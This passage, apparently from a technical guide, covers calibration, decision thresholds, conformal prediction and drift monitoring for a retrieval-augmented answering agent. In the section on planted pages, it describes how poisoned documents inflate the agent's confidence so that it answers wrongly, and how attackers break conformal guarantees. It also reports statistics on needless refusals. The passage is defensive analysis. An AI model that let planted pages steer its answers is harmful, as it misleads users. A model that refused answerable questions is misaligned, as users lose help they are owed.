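The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |share right − average probability|

The average calibration gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group, is (20 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.10 + 40 × 0 + 50 × 0.04 + 60 × 0.10) / 200 = 0.057. This average is low, but the gap is 0.10 in the highest group, which contains the answers that the agent is most likely to give. With 60 cases, a gap of that size could be due to chance, so the developer should test more cases from this group.

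An agent could get an ECE of zero by giving every case the overall share of right answers, 57.5%. The Brier score penalises this:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The Brier score for the table is about 0.20, compared with 0.24 for assigning every case a probability of 57.5%. Because the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, the developer should also report a measure of discrimination, usually AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

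### A small QPP gate

A student project at the Czech Technical University followed most of this procedure. Veselý (2026), in *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification*, designed a gate for an assistant that answers questions about Czech nuclear regulations. The gate estimates whether any of the top ten pages can answer the question, then passes the question on, declines it or refers it to a person. It uses 24 features, such as the gap between the first and tenth search scores and the number of words in the query, and doesn't read the pages.

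Across eight public document collections, the gate had an average AUROC of 0.856. A model that combined 18 older QPP measures reached 0.835. A language model that read the pages scored 0.649 and took 6.3 seconds per query, while the gate took two milliseconds. The scores were closer on the Czech regulations, where the gate reached 0.905, the combined QPP model 0.891 and the language model 0.876. Combining the gate with the language model raised the result to 0.931.

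These figures apply to collections used in the gate's training. When Veselý tested the gate on a collection left out of training, the average AUROC dropped to 0.706.

Platt scaling didn't help this gate. It raised the ECE of a version trained on all eight collections from an already low 0.031 to 0.036. It did help the language model that read the pages, whose ECE fell from 0.249 to 0.041. A developer should measure calibration before deciding whether to correct it.

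Veselý also tested "adversarial" cases, which were questions whose answers weren't in the collection and involved no planted documents. With a threshold that accepted 90% of ordinary questions, the gate wrongly accepted 12% of the unanswerable ones, and the language model accepted 28%. Unanswerable questions tend to produce low, flat search scores, which the gate can detect. Planted pages usually produce high scores, so the result is no evidence that the gate would catch them.

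### Choosing what to do

A probability becomes a decision once the developer puts a value on each outcome. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs 4 and abstaining scores 0. In DeepStress, the value of abstaining depended on how bad the documents were, but here it is fixed and the probability reflects the state of the evidence. If p is the probability of a right answer, the expected score for answering is

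p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is positive only when p is above 0.8. A penalty of 1 would lower the threshold to 0.5, which might suit a trivial question. A penalty of 99, perhaps for a drug dose, would raise it to 0.99.

In the warranty search, the agent can answer correctly either because the documents supply the right answer or because the model gets it right without them.

P(right) = P(sufficient) × source accuracy + P(insufficient) × unaided accuracy

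Suppose the documents are sufficient with a probability of 0.8, the source is right 90% of the time and the model alone is right 30% of the time. The probability of a correct answer is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, just below the threshold. This formula assumes that the model always reads sufficient documents correctly. Joren and colleagues found that it sometimes doesn't, so the real figure would be somewhat lower.

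Answering now has an expected score of −0.10, slightly worse than abstaining. Another search may do better. Suppose it has an even chance of raising the probability to 0.90, for example by finding the manual, or of lowering it to 0.66. Searching deducts 0.05 points for time and computing. A member of staff would be right 98% of the time, but asking one deducts 0.80 points.

| Choice | Expected score |
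|---|---|
| Answer now | −0.10 |
| Abstain | 0.00 |
| Ask a member of staff | 0.10 |
| Search again, and abstain if the probability falls | 0.20 |
| Search again, and ask staff if the probability falls | 0.25 |

The agent should therefore search again. It needs a limit on the number of searches, because the benefit depends on the next search finding something new. If it rewords the query and gets the same five pages, it loses 0.05 points each time without improving the answer.

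Small errors in the probability matter little near the threshold, since the expected score is close to zero on both sides. A large error can lower the expected score substantially, and an attacker can cause one.

### When planted pages raise the probability

Suppose someone plants pages that clearly state that this dishwasher has a five-year warranty. The probability that the documents are sufficient rises to 0.95, which is accurate in a sense, because they do contain a plausible, definite answer. The agent still uses 0.9 for source accuracy, perhaps because the pages are on a hacked site with a good record, but the true figure for these pages is 0.2.

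| | Calculation | Probability of a right answer | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent computes | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 | 0.87 | +0.35 |
| The truth | 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.3 | 0.21 | −2.98 |

The attack makes the agent answer at once, and the answer is wrong about four times out of five. Otherwise, the agent would have searched again and might have found the manual. A reliability table built from earlier, honest pages would not have revealed the problem, because an estimate of 0.87 may have been well calibrated on those pages.

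The separate figure for source accuracy limits the damage if the attacker uses a new site. An earlier example gave sources without a record a starting accuracy of 0.6. With that figure, the agent would compute 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.59 and wouldn't answer. A developer can also cap the retrieval signal, so that an unusually close match between page and query adds no more confidence than a normal good one. With a cap of 0.8 on sufficiency, the agent would compute 0.78 even for the hacked site, and would search again. It would then have another chance to find the manual, although 0.78 is still far too high.

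However high the probability, it gives the pages no authority over what the agent does.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction appears to offer a mathematical guarantee, which would be stronger than calibration. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate, and the method finds the threshold that achieves it.

Suppose a model rates how strongly each page supports a claim, from 0 to 1, and the developer wants the agent to keep at least one supporting page 90% of the time. The developer takes 99 past claims for which people have marked the supporting pages and records the highest rating among those pages for each claim. The developer then sorts these 99 ratings from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as the threshold. If it is 0.35, the agent keeps every page rated 0.35 or higher.

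If the new claim is like the old ones, its best rating is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among the 99 old best ratings. In 90 of those ranks it is at or above the threshold, which gives the 90% guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the ratings are inaccurate, but poor ratings lower the threshold, so the agent has to keep more pages.

The guarantee can therefore require many pages. In Veselý's test on 517 pages of Czech regulations, half the questions needed at least 106 pages for a 95% guarantee. For an 80% guarantee, the median was eight.

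*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a method that selects supporting and contradicting passages separately. One claim in the paper's data was that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain date. Two versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph gave 40,625 and 40,627, and the method put one in each set. An agent using this method for the warranty would see pages A and B as support for "two years" and pages C and D as evidence against it.

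The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new case could just as well have been any of the old ones. On data like those used to set the thresholds, Jenkins and Cardei's method stayed within 5.4 percentage points of its targets. On a different set of claims, it fell short by up to 12.7 points. Setting separate thresholds for different groups of claims closed much of the gap for supporting evidence. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that long research tasks routinely violate the assumptions behind such guarantees.

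An attacker deliberately violates exchangeability by choosing which questions to target and writing pages unlike those in the developer's records. If planted pages push every genuine page out of the results, no threshold can bring the genuine ones back. The attack may barely lower the average success rate. For example, a method that keeps genuine support for 90% of ordinary questions and for none of the 5% under attack still succeeds 85.5% of the time.

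The method can mislead the agent even when its guarantee holds, because it guarantees at least one genuinely supporting page but doesn't limit how many planted pages come with it. As Jenkins and Cardei put it, "Inclusion is not truth," since a page can also support a claim that is false.

Adding known attacks to the past cases would help only against similar ones. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) demonstrates an attack that defeats the guarantee by exploiting models' tendency to conform. It also cites an earlier proof that the shortfall is at most a measure of how far the new cases depart from exchangeability. A developer can't calculate that limit for an attack nobody has seen.

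### Good sources that the agent rejects

Caution about unfamiliar sources can lower the agent's score. With a starting accuracy of 0.6, the agent would never answer from a new source alone, even if it were the website of a new dishwasher manufacturer. If such sources are in fact right 90% of the time, answering 100 questions from them would earn 90 − 40 = 50 points, while rejecting them all would earn nothing.

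A relevance model can make the same mistake. Yalavarthi found that CRAG's model gave a low score to a correct document about who directed *Titanic*, apparently because the model's training data contained few film titles. This was one of only nine cases he examined closely.

A second source can solve the problem by confirming the answer. Suppose another new site, also rated 0.6, independently gives the same warranty period. With three possible wrong answers, the log-odds method for weighing sources gives an 87% chance that the two sites are right. The total then rises to 0.95 × 0.87 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.84, which is high enough to answer. But the sites must be independent, because an attacker can easily set up two.

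For questions that a model may already know, Zhou and colleagues suggest first checking its confidence without documents. The agent considers refusing only if neither its own knowledge nor a change in its confidence after reading the documents suggests that it can answer. With ten irrelevant documents, Qwen's rate of needless refusals was 28.2% using this method, compared with 77.0% using a single confidence threshold.

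Training a model to refuse can increase needless refusals. Zhou and colleagues tested one method that taught Qwen to answer "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. When all ten documents were irrelevant, its needless refusals rose from 35.5% to 67.8%.

If the agent never answers from new sources, its log will contain no evidence that they were right. The developer should therefore have someone check a random sample of rejected pages each month and add the results to the record. A separate reliability table for little-known sources would show whether the agent's probabilities for them are too low.

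### Detecting drift

Even a well-calibrated agent can become unreliable as its documents and users' questions change. Veselý warns that predictors like his gate need monitoring and periodic retraining. A developer can check for this drift in three ways.

The most direct test of calibration is to compare the agent's probabilities with outcomes. Suppose staff check 100 recent answers to which the agent gave a probability of 0.9. If the agent is well calibrated, about 90 should be right. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so 87 right answers would be within normal variation, while 78 would be strong evidence that the agent is no longer well calibrated.

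Outcomes take time to collect, so the developer can also monitor the signals. If 5% of searches during calibration had a retrieval estimate above some value, about 50 of the next 1,000 should too, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 80 would need an explanation, which might be a new search engine, a popular product with many good pages, or a set of planted pages.

Neither check would detect an attack on five questions. For topics where a wrong answer would do the most harm, the developer can keep a fixed list of questions with known answers and put them to the agent every week. If the agent's answer about the dishwasher's warranty changes from two years to five although the manufacturer hasn't changed its terms, someone should look at the new pages. Until then, the agent can refer warranty questions to staff.
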